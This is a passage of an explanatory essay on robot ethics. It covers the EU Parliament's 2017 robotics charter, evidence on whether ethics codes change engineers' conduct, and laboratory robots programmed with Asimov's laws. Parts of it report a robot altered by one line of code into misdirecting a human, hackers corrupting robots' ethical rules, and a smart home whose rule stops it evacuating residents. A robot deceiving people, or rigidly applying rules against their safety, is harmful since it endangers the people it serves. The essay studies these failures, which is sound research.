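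Learned models make it hard to keep the promise of an explanation for every important decision. Members knew of the difficulty, since in recital H they praised machine learning but also listed "understandability" among its challenges. A short explanation in words would be easy to follow, but might not match what the model computed. Rerunning the model on altered inputs gives investigators useful evidence, but does not put its computations into a readable form.

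On a strict reading, paragraph 12 would bar large learned models from decisions that seriously affect people, and engineers would have to use shorter, hand-written rules instead. The designers' licence calls only for tools that help provide an explanation, "even if limited", of a robot's behaviour to experts, operators and users, so a company could meet the licence and still fail paragraph 12.

### A care robot and a refused tablet

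A person's interests and choices can conflict. Suppose a robot brings an 80-year-old woman a blood-pressure tablet every morning, and one morning she refuses it because the tablets make her dizzy.

Under beneficence, the robot should act in her best interests. Her doctor prescribed the tablet for good reasons, so the robot could remind her to take it, explain what it is for, or call a nurse. But it is not obvious what is best for her, since high blood pressure may cause a stroke years later and dizziness may cause a fall that afternoon. The prescription does not settle this, because the doctor may not have known about the dizziness.

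If a woman refuses her tablet, non-maleficence forbids the robot to force it on her or crush it into her porridge. It does not clearly forbid the robot to accept her refusal and leave, because it covers only harm the robot does. Under Asimov's First Law, the robot would have to prevent the harm from the missed dose, and might well crush the tablet into her porridge to do so. Telling her daughter could also be harmful if the two are on bad terms.

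The charter defines autonomy as a decision about "the terms of interaction with robots", so it supports the woman's right to tell the machine to stop nagging. Her right to refuse the medicine itself rests on the code's broader language about dignity and self-determination. Her decision must also be informed, so the robot should tell her what she risks by missing the dose, without threats. If she has dementia and believes she has already taken the tablet, her refusal may not be informed. The charter gives the designer no test for such a case.

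Justice, as the charter defines it, mostly concerns whether the user can afford the robot, but it also has some bearing on the design. If a robot calls a nurse at every refusal, a nurse must be available to answer. A cheaper service without one would leave poorer users alone with a machine that can only repeat itself.

If a patient refuses her tablet, a sensible designer might have the robot ask why, offer once to call the nurse, and record what happened. The patient could have chosen, when the robot first arrived, whom it should alert and after how many missed doses. This fits the charter's idea of agreed terms, but it places autonomy above beneficence except where she has agreed otherwise. Many doctors would accept that ranking for a competent adult, though it is the designer's own, and another designer could cite the same charter to put her health first. If she asked the company to delete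 the record of her refusal and had a stroke a week later, her family might never learn whether the robot had offered the tablet.

### From draft to vote

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, according to the European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study of the proposals. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, led the work. Delvaux's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) appeared on 31 May 2016. In June 2016, the Parliament's foresight unit published an expert study of robots and other computer systems that act on the physical world. The study highlighted questions of liability and risks to jobs, privacy and safety, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017). The unit also helped to draw up the charter.

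Six other committees gave opinions, and Parltrack lists 926 amendments. The draft already included the charter, the licences and a heading on access to code. It also stated that AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". Members proposed various ways to soften this, and the adopted text has "in the long-term" instead. The adopted text also dropped the draft's heading on companies' disclosure of their use of robots.

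The proposals on jobs caused more disagreement than those on ethics. In *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the version that the committee sent to the full Parliament, Delvaux (2017) suggested examining a tax on robots' work to help retrain people who lost their jobs. Members voted to remove this suggestion and a call for debate on a basic income. Insurance Journal (2017) reported Delvaux's complaint that they had "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes a tweet in which Delvaux blamed a "coalition of the right".

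Three different results circulate for the final vote. The summary on the Parliament's own website, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The roll call in the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017) in their Polish edition, contradicts it. The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The figure of 451 belongs to a vote on one word, "strictly", in a recital about when manufacturers and owners could be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. The minutes give these results:

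| Vote on 16 February 2017 | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 396 | 123 | 85 |
| Beneficence | 606 | 12 | 2 |
| Non-maleficence | 550 | 58 | 3 |
| Autonomy | 507 | 70 | 35 |
| Justice | 515 | 68 | 31 |
| Deleting the option of electronic persons | 285 | 313 | 20 |
| Keeping the recital on a robot tax | 288 | 302 | 22 |
| Keeping the call for debate on a basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 |
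| Keeping the word "strictly" | 451 | 138 | 20 |

The four principles received much more support than the resolution that contained them. Almost all members could vote for robots that act in people's interests, since this placed no burden on anyone. But 58 members voted against the principle that robots should not harm humans, 45 of them from the conservative ECR group. The minutes don't record why. The liberal ALDE group, which had requested the separate votes on the principles, also obtained one on a single word in paragraph 12, probably the "every" in "every transaction". The Parliament kept the word.

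### The dispute over electronic persons

In paragraph 59 the Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of compensating people whom robots injure, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Point (f), which received most of the publicity, was a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament asked the Commission only to study this status, and did not create it.

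Supporters saw electronic personhood as a legal device. Law and Innovation's *European Commission outlined next steps towards new EU rules in robotics* (2017), a blog post, compares it to the legal personality of a company, which can sue and be sued although it is not a human being. The argument for it starts from recital AF, according to which the traditional rules may fail to identify anyone who has to pay when a robot decides for itself. For example, a household robot might learn over several months to push chairs out of its way, and one evening push one behind a guest, who falls. The manufacturer can show that the software was sound when it left the factory, and the owner followed the manual. The guest could then claim against the robot as an electronic person, and the robot's fund would pay.

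*Delvaux report adopted* (2017), from the bioethics news site Gènéthique, carries a statement by the campaign group Europe for Family, which argued that legal identity would give machines rights and duties and confuse "man and machine". The group also argued that the manufacturer, designer, owner and user would all escape responsibility. Delvaux had tried to answer the first objection in the plenary debate by telling members that robots are not human beings and that nobody proposed to treat them as such, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

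The worry about responsibility is more serious, and the resolution gives it some support. Another option in the same list would limit the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contribute to a fund. A manufacturer might then pay a fixed sum and have less reason to prevent accidents. However, paragraph 56 states that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage", and that a person's responsibility should grow with their part in training the robot. Under paragraph 52, a future law should not reduce a victim's compensation merely because a robot caused the injury.

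The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks. A company has directors whom a court can question and owners who lose money when it pays damages. A robot has neither, and no money except what people put into its fund. Insurance or a fund, which are among the other options in paragraph 59, could compensate the guest without making the robot a person. Personhood would add a defendant to sue and perhaps a way to handle contracts that machines make by themselves, which is a small gain for such a large change. A further drawback of any scheme that pays regardless of fault is that the victim no longer needs the source code to win a claim, so someone else has to want to find out why the robot pushed the chair.

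An attempt to delete point (f) failed by 28 votes. Most Socialists, including Delvaux, voted to keep it, nearly all the Greens voted to remove it, and the centre-right split. Gènéthique mistook this result for the vote on the whole report. The Greens still largely supported the resolution. Greens/EFA's *EU Commission must create a legal framework* (2017), a press release from the same day, stressed legal access to the source code of AI programs. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), an opinion piece, called it "a great shame" that most headlines had been about personhood, and judged the code of conduct for engineers to be the most important proposal.

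### The Commission's reply

The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's recommendations, but had to give its reasons if it refused, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained. Its formal reply is document SP(2017)310. On 16 May 2017, the Commission also published a paper announcing initiatives in response to the resolution. According to the National Law Review, these concerned liability for defective products, product safety, the certification and insurance of self-driving cars, and research funding.

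Those plans addressed the Parliament's concerns about liability and insurance, areas where the EU already had rules it could revise. The EU introduced binding requirements for logs and the disclosure of evidence only years later, in separate laws on AI, machinery and defective products.

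## Whether a written code changes what engineers do

The European Parliament's code for robotics engineers was voluntary, so it could make robots safer only if engineers read it and then worked differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) first adopted a similar code of ethics in 1972, revised it in 2018, and describes it as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) of North Carolina State University found no sign that showing developers the ACM code changed what they said they would do.

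### The 2018 experiment

The participants were 63 students on a software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to the same eleven scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

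The researchers had first tried asking colleagues about their own dilemmas, but feared that participants would not remember any or would not want to discuss them. They based most of the scenarios on posts from a programmers' question-and-answer site, on subjects such as collecting users' data, poor code and honesty to customers. They took the other four from an earlier experiment on business students by Cleek and Leonard, whose design they were partly repeating. Because people don't need a code to make easy choices, the researchers preferred scenarios that had divided a trial group.

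Two scenarios resembled real scandals. In one, the developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took its code home before joining Uber. In the other, the developer could write software that cheats a test, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars that cut their pollution to legal levels only when they detected an inspection.

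Seeing the code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. The researchers tracked whether students opened the code, and excluding two who had barely looked at it did not change the result. In the scenario about cheating software, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see the code.

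### What the experiment could not detect

With about fifty professionals in each group, chance alone often produces a gap of ten percentage points. A code that changed the mind of one developer in ten would therefore probably have gone unnoticed. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have given significant results.

The control group had also joined a company with strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore compared the ACM's text with a general assurance about ethics, and the result might have been different if the control group's company had never mentioned ethics. Some of the control group may also have absorbed the code's ideas earlier, since 39 of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code.

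The questionnaire measured intentions in a single sitting, so it could not detect the effect of teaching a code throughout a degree, or of a manager disciplining people who break it. Participants also could not propose a third option or ask a colleague for support. On the other hand, they had no deadline to meet and no bonus to lose, pressures that might make a code less effective at work. In a university press release (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill still called it "an admirable thing" for the ACM to maintain a code, but asked what else the profession could do.

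When the researchers asked students afterwards whether they had recognised any news stories, nineteen mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the nineteen had chosen to write the cheating software, and students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to write it. Perhaps a story about real consequences is more persuasive than a principle. But the researchers did not assign the story at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

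Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect. A meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) cited by Mittelstadt (2019) in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* may explain the difference. Simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes did have an effect where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. The company in the 2018 experiment was fictional, so it could not make its code part of a workplace culture or enforce it.

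### Later evidence from companies

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have been published, either with software developers or with robot engineers. Later papers often cite it as settled evidence, as *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) does. Most newer studies survey people about their work instead of testing whether a code changes what they do.

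The most informative of these is about AI products in general, not robots. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), including Mittelstadt, interviewed 25 product managers, who coordinate the teams that build a product, and surveyed 303 people in related jobs. Respondents whose organisations had principles for responsible AI were more likely to report each of eight practices, from protecting data to auditing AI tools. The pattern was similar for organisations with specific policies or committed leaders.

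Smith and colleagues write that some practices become "up to fourteen times more likely", but this figure, the largest in the study, is a ratio of odds. It relates company policies to adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. If 5 per cent of people at companies without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43 per cent of people at companies with one did, roughly nine times the share. The survey also cannot show that the policy caused the testing, because a company that already cares about safety may both write policies and pay for tests.

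The interviews describe pressures that a code has to overcome. One manager complained that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff", and 77 per cent of survey respondents said they or their team were unclear about what responsibility looked like. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, 14 of the 22 who answered about prioritising deadlines said it interfered with ethical considerations. *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, and concluded that companies do not sufficiently put ethical guidelines into practice in daily work. Both samples are small, but the findings are consistent with those of the larger study.

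In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

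A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The high scores are ambiguous too, because a company might have done the same work without promising anything. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and had no monitoring system. On this evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the promises changed much.

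### The case for a charter

A charter gives people in different jobs a common vocabulary. An engineer, a lawyer and a nurse discussing a lifting robot can all ask who is accountable for it, even if they disagree about the answer. Published charters also disagree about this, but using the same word makes the difference easy to find. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) includes IBM's principles, which make designers and developers responsible, and those of the ACM's policy council, which put responsibility on the institutions that use an algorithm.

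Charters can also offer guidance before a law exists. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or let others do so. Engadget's *Boston Dynamics and other industry heavyweights pledge not to build war robots* noted that the letter was non-binding. It was still more definite than most charters, because outsiders can check whether a signatory sells armed robots, though they can't as easily check what its customers attach to them. According to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, also asked for a policy that "prohibits bad actors from misusing" the technology.

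Staff can cite a code when they object to an instruction. A junior engineer who says a robot needs another month of tests may find it easier to point to a rule the company has signed than to argue from conscience. One of Smith and colleagues' interviewees said a leader's commitment "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about". But somebody must still be willing to act on the objection. Volkswagen engineers raised objections with management, according to McNamara and colleagues, but they did not go to the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

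Legislators and standards bodies can use a charter as a first draft. A standard on ethical robot design drew on the British principles of 2010, and Chinese officials have moved from ethics principles towards mandatory standards. A drafter who starts from a charter can see which ideas attracted support and which caused arguments. The drafter must still turn each idea into something an inspector can test, as the Korean standards agency did.

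### Vague terms, missing sanctions and delay

If a principle is vague enough, everyone can sign it. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords proposed that AI should be developed "for the common good and benefit of humanity", which no company is likely to oppose. Mittelstadt argues that terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" have several reasonable meanings that lead to different requirements. Two designers of hospital delivery robots could sign the same charter requiring fairness, then program one robot to serve wards in the order they call and the other to go first to the ward with the sickest patients.

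Few charters set up anyone to interpret them as courts interpret laws, which weakens the defence that laws are vague too. A better defence is that drafters can choose to be specific. The same Lords committee proposed that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, a principle that a maker of self-targeting weapons could not honestly sign. Researchers could partly test how much vagueness matters by giving several engineering teams the same principle and comparing the robots they design.

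The lack of sanctions is a more serious objection. The ACM can expel a member, but programmers generally don't need a licence, so an expelled member can keep working. Defenders can reply that employers can supply the penalty by making a code part of contracts and promotions. The evidence favours enforcement. The meta-analysis found an effect only for codes that organisations enforced. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, clear incentives were associated with more audits and more tests for bias, but not with significantly more attention to data privacy. Neither source shows how heavy a penalty has to be to have an effect.

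Companies may also use principles to delay regulation. Mittelstadt argues that a public promise gives policymakers a reason not to write new rules, and that developers give up nothing by signing. A counterargument is that a charter can also hasten a law. The European Parliament attached its 2017 charter to a request for legislation, and the robot makers asked for government action in their letter. These examples show that a charter need not be a delaying tactic, but not how often it is one. Measuring that would require knowing what legislators would have done without the charter. Lobbying records could help if they showed companies citing their own principles as a reason to reject a bill.

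### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI charters borrow the four principles of medical ethics, as the European Parliament did. By 2019 at least 84 groups had published principles or similar statements for AI. Mittelstadt doubts that principles will work as well in AI as they have in medicine, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

The first is a common aim. Doctors are supposed to put the patient's health first, and the law supports that duty. A company developing AI owes its main duty to shareholders, and the people its product affects may not be its customers. For example, a warehouse robot may endanger a worker, but the employer is the one who chose and paid for it. A defender of charters could answer that hospitals and drug companies also need money. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to profit. If so, the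 comparison is mainly an argument for regulating robot makers, not for discarding their principles. Surveys can't settle whose interests ought to come first, because that is an ethical question.

AI also lacks medicine's long professional history. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and doctors have revised their standards after scandals such as the Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared experience. But every profession starts without a history, and medicine's history supports writing principles early. It gives little reason to expect principles to prevent abuse by themselves, since the Tuskegee study began long after the first American code.

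The third missing element is proven methods for turning principles into practice. Medicine has ethics committees, licensing boards and a record of decided cases. Methods for building values into technology exist, but when Mittelstadt was writing, researchers had tried them mostly in universities. Newer evidence shows that programmers can at least write specific rules. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 files that instruct AI coding agents, programs that write and change software. About 39 per cent contained a statement matching one of Australia's eight AI ethics principles. For example, programmers expressed accountability as an instruction to get a human's approval before deleting something.

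Gao and colleagues acknowledge that many of these instructions may simply be good engineering, and they did not test whether the agents obey them. The programmers applied the principles selectively. Of the 93 files on fairness that the researchers read closely, most dealt with accessibility or translation into other languages, and none with discrimination. Most of the rules protected developers and others working on the software, and few concerned society at large. Mittelstadt objected that nobody had proved a method, and that objection still holds for these files.

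Finally, a negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose a licence, whereas AI developers face few comparable risks outside areas such as data protection. Robot makers differ from most software companies because safety rules and liability for defective products already apply to machines. Injuries caused by a robot are also easier to notice than the harm from a biased credit score. Mittelstadt observes that developers may never learn how their decisions affected people, while the effects of a doctor's decisions are often immediate. In this respect, a robot dropping a patient is more like a medical error than like other harm from AI, provided that someone can find out why it happened.

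Mittelstadt wants independent audits, and licences for people who develop high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police. A professional body could then revoke a developer's licence, but licensing would have less effect on decisions that engineers do not make. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) recommends that engineers deliberate about ethical problems in their own work, but treats the decision whether to build a product at all as a matter of business ethics. Because engineers do not make all the decisions, Mittelstadt argues that ethical rules should cover companies and their business models as well as individual developers.

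## Asimov's First Law built into laboratory robots

A written code may not change what engineers do, so another option is to program its rules into the robot. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot programmed with part of the First Law, which steered other robots, standing in for humans, away from a hole. In 2017, the European Parliament nonetheless held that Asimov's laws could not be converted into machine code.

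### How the consequence engine works

The researchers called their robot A, after Asimov, and the stand-in humans H and H2. Robot A has a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts the results of an action before the robot performs it. Every half second the engine goes through four steps:

1. It lists the possible actions. In the experiments these were about 30 points on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal, to which the robot could drive.
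2. It simulates each action ten seconds ahead, on the assumption that the human keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed.
3. It scores the predicted danger to the robot and to the human. Safety scores 0, a low-speed collision 4, and a likely fall into the hole 10.
4. It chooses. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the "least unsafe" outcome for the human.

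Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a robot and a human who are both heading for the hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls in |

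The human's scores differ, so the second half of the rule applies. The robot turns right and bumps into her because that gives her the lowest score, 4, although the robot would have been perfectly safe standing still.

The rule doesn't always protect the robot. Suppose the human is walking away from the hole, so that only a collision could hurt her. Her four scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they still differ, the rule selects all three actions that score 0 for her, including one that sends the robot into the hole. A later version of the rule, in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015), fixes this by first keeping the actions that are best for humans, then choosing from those the ones that are best for the robot.

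On the physical robot, the team replaced the fixed scores with a formula. One part draws A towards its goal. A stronger part, which applies only when the simulation predicts danger to another robot, draws A towards that robot.

The team also made A's task much easier than a real rescue. The hole was a virtual square, 60 centimetres across, and they told A where it was. Overhead cameras tracked every robot, and the simulator ran on a laptop. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it turned away from nearby objects, so A could save it by getting in its way.

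### Two humans in danger

The researchers tested three conditions:

| Condition | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Not stated | A avoided the hole every time |
| A and one "human" | Not stated | A saved the human every time |
| A and two "humans" | 33 | A saved both in 3 runs, one in 16 and neither in 14 |

The widely reported figure of 14 failures in 33 runs is correct. In the paper, A saved at least one human in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent. These percentages match the counts in Winfield's (2014) blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

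The failures happened because H and H2 started at equal distances from the hole, so neither rescue scored clearly better, and the engine kept no memory of its previous choice. A would start towards one human, then the next calculation would favour the other and A would turn round. According to Winfield, there was clearly time to save one of the humans. An article in New Scientist, which Gizmodo quoted, instead put the failures down to the robot "fretting over its decision". The successes were partly luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, and sometimes the engine detected danger to one human first.

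The scores in the table show how this happens. Driving towards H scores 14, because A bumps into H (4) and H2 falls in (10). Driving towards H2 also scores 14. With finer measurements the totals might be 13.9 and 14.1, and a tiny error could reverse them half a second later. If A changed course only for an improvement of at least one point, it would carry on towards H and probably get there in time.

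Winfield and colleagues left out any rule for choosing between the humans because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide that a child comes before an adult. But a rule that makes the robot stick to its choice does not favour anyone, and it could have prevented many of the 14 failures.

Such a rule also needs a way to make the initial choice. The later robot in Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017) overrides its current course only when the best action scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. This prevents needless switching, but if two rescues score the same, the robot might never start either. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had dealt with this in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that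 finds two options equally bad picks one at random and keeps to it. A real robot would also have to give up a rescue that it could no longer complete or that the human no longer needed.

### All three laws, and one changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield programmed all three laws into a NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall, with a second NAO as the human. One of two locations in the arena was dangerous. The program gave each robot a safety score between 0 and 1 according to its predicted distance *d* from the danger, in metres:

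safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres away and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the human's predicted score was 0.75 or lower, the robot used only that score. Above 0.75, it also factored in its own safety and whether it was obeying an order.

Four experiments tested the ranking of the laws. Without an order, the robot avoided the dangerous place. When the human ordered it there, it went. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot blocked the way, although this took it closer to the danger than the human was. In the last experiment, the robot had an order to go elsewhere, but it stopped the human before carrying out the order. The robot could walk more than twice as fast as the human, which made interception easier.

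Vanderelst and Winfield then adapted this system to a guessing game, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). The "human" had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct, but the robot knew. The robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. For each action, it predicted where both players would end up and gave each player a score that rose with distance from the wrong button.

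The ethical version of the robot used only the human's score. If she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms to direct her to the right one. Otherwise it left her alone. The researchers then changed a single line of code so that the program used the robot's own score. This competitive robot went to the correct button itself and blocked the human if she was going there too. In a third version, that line negated the human's score. The robot pointed her to the wrong button when she was heading for the right one, and did nothing when she was already heading for the wrong one.

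The ethical and aggressive robots need the same abilities, because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong outside the laboratory. A manufacturer could add subtle unethical behaviour for profit. A user or engineer could choose the wrong settings. Hackers could alter the rules in a whole fleet of driverless cars. Fixed settings would deal with careless users, and encryption would make hacking harder, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

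Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, backed by legislation against misuse, in the first version of the paper (2016). By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, even with strong governance.

The experiment shows how little a person with access to the code has to change, but not how easily an attacker could get access or whether a robot without explicit ethics is safer. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them, and an attacker could use the same predictions to make it hit them. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this would be much harder than corrupting an ethical robot, whose behaviour depends on a few explicit rules, but they did not test the comparison. Their result is a better argument for protecting the rules than for leaving them out. A charter that asks for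 ethical software should therefore also specify who may alter it and how an owner can check that the robot is running the approved version.

### Whether the laws can be programmed

These robots show that Asimov's laws can be programmed, but only for harm that the programmers had defined as closeness to a hole or a marked spot. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield explains that a simulator can estimate consequences, but it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, write that people can work with prescriptions but "for machines we need algorithms". An algorithm has to reduce a broad term such as "harm" to one clear meaning, and most of the law is lost in that reduction. There are four kinds of difficulty, and engineering can solve only some of them.

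Defining harm is the oldest of these problems. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, imagined a program that is ordered to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint forbids any action that makes a stated condition false, for example that every file either exists or has a backup on tape. It overrides orders, so the program must back up the file before deleting it, free the space another way or refuse. A "restore" constraint, such as compressing files again after use, applies only at the end of the task, and an order can override it. This works for files because somebody can list the conditions that matter, but nobody can write a complete list for a person's body, feelings and interests.

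Some researchers define harm by comparison instead. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. By this test, robot A does not harm the human by bumping into her at the edge of the hole, since she would otherwise have fallen in. The same bump on open ground would be harmful. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a scale of outcomes from 0 to 1 and a default value to compare them with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies both causal and counterfactual definitions to an AI system's internal model of the world. These definitions make the comparison precise, but someone still has to supply the values, such as how much a patient's sleep is worth when a care robot wakes her to give her medicine.

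Even a perfect definition is useless if the robot cannot predict what will happen. Robot A could assume that humans move in straight lines because the engine corrected its forecast twice a second and because H mostly did move that way, whereas a real pedestrian may stop to answer the phone. The robot must also recognise a human, which the overhead cameras did for A. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Robin Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it was only avoiding sources of heat. Better sensors and simulators can reduce such errors but not remove them. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled robots, still lists unsafe decisions in open, partly observed surroundings as a primary concern.

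*Counterfactual harm* points out that "allow to come to harm", in the First Law's clause about inaction, could mean causing harm by doing nothing, or merely failing to help. Weld and Etzioni's first constraint covers only damage that the program itself does, so the program need not protect a file that is already unprotected. The consequence engine instead scores standing still like any other action, so a robot that could save someone has to try.

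Some earlier robots had an ethical layer that could only veto actions proposed by the rest of their software. In 2019 Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argued in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that a veto is not enough to fulfil the duty to rescue, because the right action may be one that the rest of the software never proposed. When every proposed task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner in their robot suggests three points where the robot could intercept her. But the duty to rescue doesn't specify how far ahead the robot must look. A robot that looks ten seconds ahead will ignore a danger eleven seconds away, while one that looks a year ahead might confiscate its owner's cigarettes, so the engineer who sets the limit decides how far the robot may interfere in people's lives.

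Finally, the robot must rank harms to different people, and Asimov's laws do not help when two humans are in danger and it can save only one. Dennis and colleagues add up the harm to all humans and choose the smallest total. This method gives a poor result with the scores from 2014. Three people in minor collisions score 12 and one person in the hole scores 10, so the robot would let one person fall to spare three people minor collisions. A programmer could raise the score for a fall to 1,000, but would then be deciding how many injuries are as bad as a death. Better sensors or more computing power would not settle that ethical question.

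Strict priority is no better in some cases. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot let a robot save itself from destruction by moving slightly too close to a person. The system also treats a given outcome as equally bad in every context, which is too simple for a home where a robot has to weigh privacy against reporting a problem.

### Proving that a robot follows its rules

Besides testing such robots, researchers have tried to prove that they obey their rules. They use model checking, in which a program checks every possible run of a system for violations of a stated property. The method suits a small set of explicit rules much better than a trained model with millions of weights.

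Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the hole experiment on a five-by-five grid. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that the humans were always safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it had to reach. One human never fell in, and the other had about a 72 per cent probability of falling in. These figures come from a crude simulation in which the robot always moved first to the far corner, so they do not predict how real robots would perform.

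The researchers then checked the consequence engine by itself, feeding it every combination of four possible outcomes for each of four actions. They proved that if the engine selected an action that would put the human in the hole, every other action would do so too. Bremner and colleagues used the same method on rules written for a physical robot. They represented Asimov's laws as a series of comparisons between tasks, with the First Law first, and proved that the program respected this order. The robot also records its ethical reasoning so people can examine it later. The proof covers only the choice among predicted outcomes, so a robot that follows all three laws can still let the human fall if its simulator wrongly predicts that she will stop.

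A proof also cannot show that the rules are the right ones. Dennis and Fisher (2024) illustrate this in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* with a smart home they programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. Under this principle, an action with good and bad effects is acceptable only if the good outweighs the bad and the bad effect is not the means to the good one. The home could switch on the lights and start an evacuation. Having the lights on scored −1 because they used electricity, and the residents' safety scored +10.

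In the model, a fire broke out at night and the residents could not leave without light. Switching on the lights and evacuating would have scored +9 in total. But the lights counted as a slightly bad effect, and the principle forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The program applied this rule correctly, so the home did not evacuate anyone.

The researchers disagreed for some time about how to correct this. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later effect of having the lights on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation. They conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough, since many of them would have missed the problem when reading the same rules. Dennis and Fisher therefore also check specific scenarios, for example that the home always evacuates in a fire, day or night. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification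 and Validation* (2025) describes another check, in which researchers give a machine and an ethicist the same dilemma and compare their answers. Both methods can reveal a bad rule, but only if somebody thinks to test the relevant case, such as a fire in a dark house.

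## Google DeepMind's robot constitution

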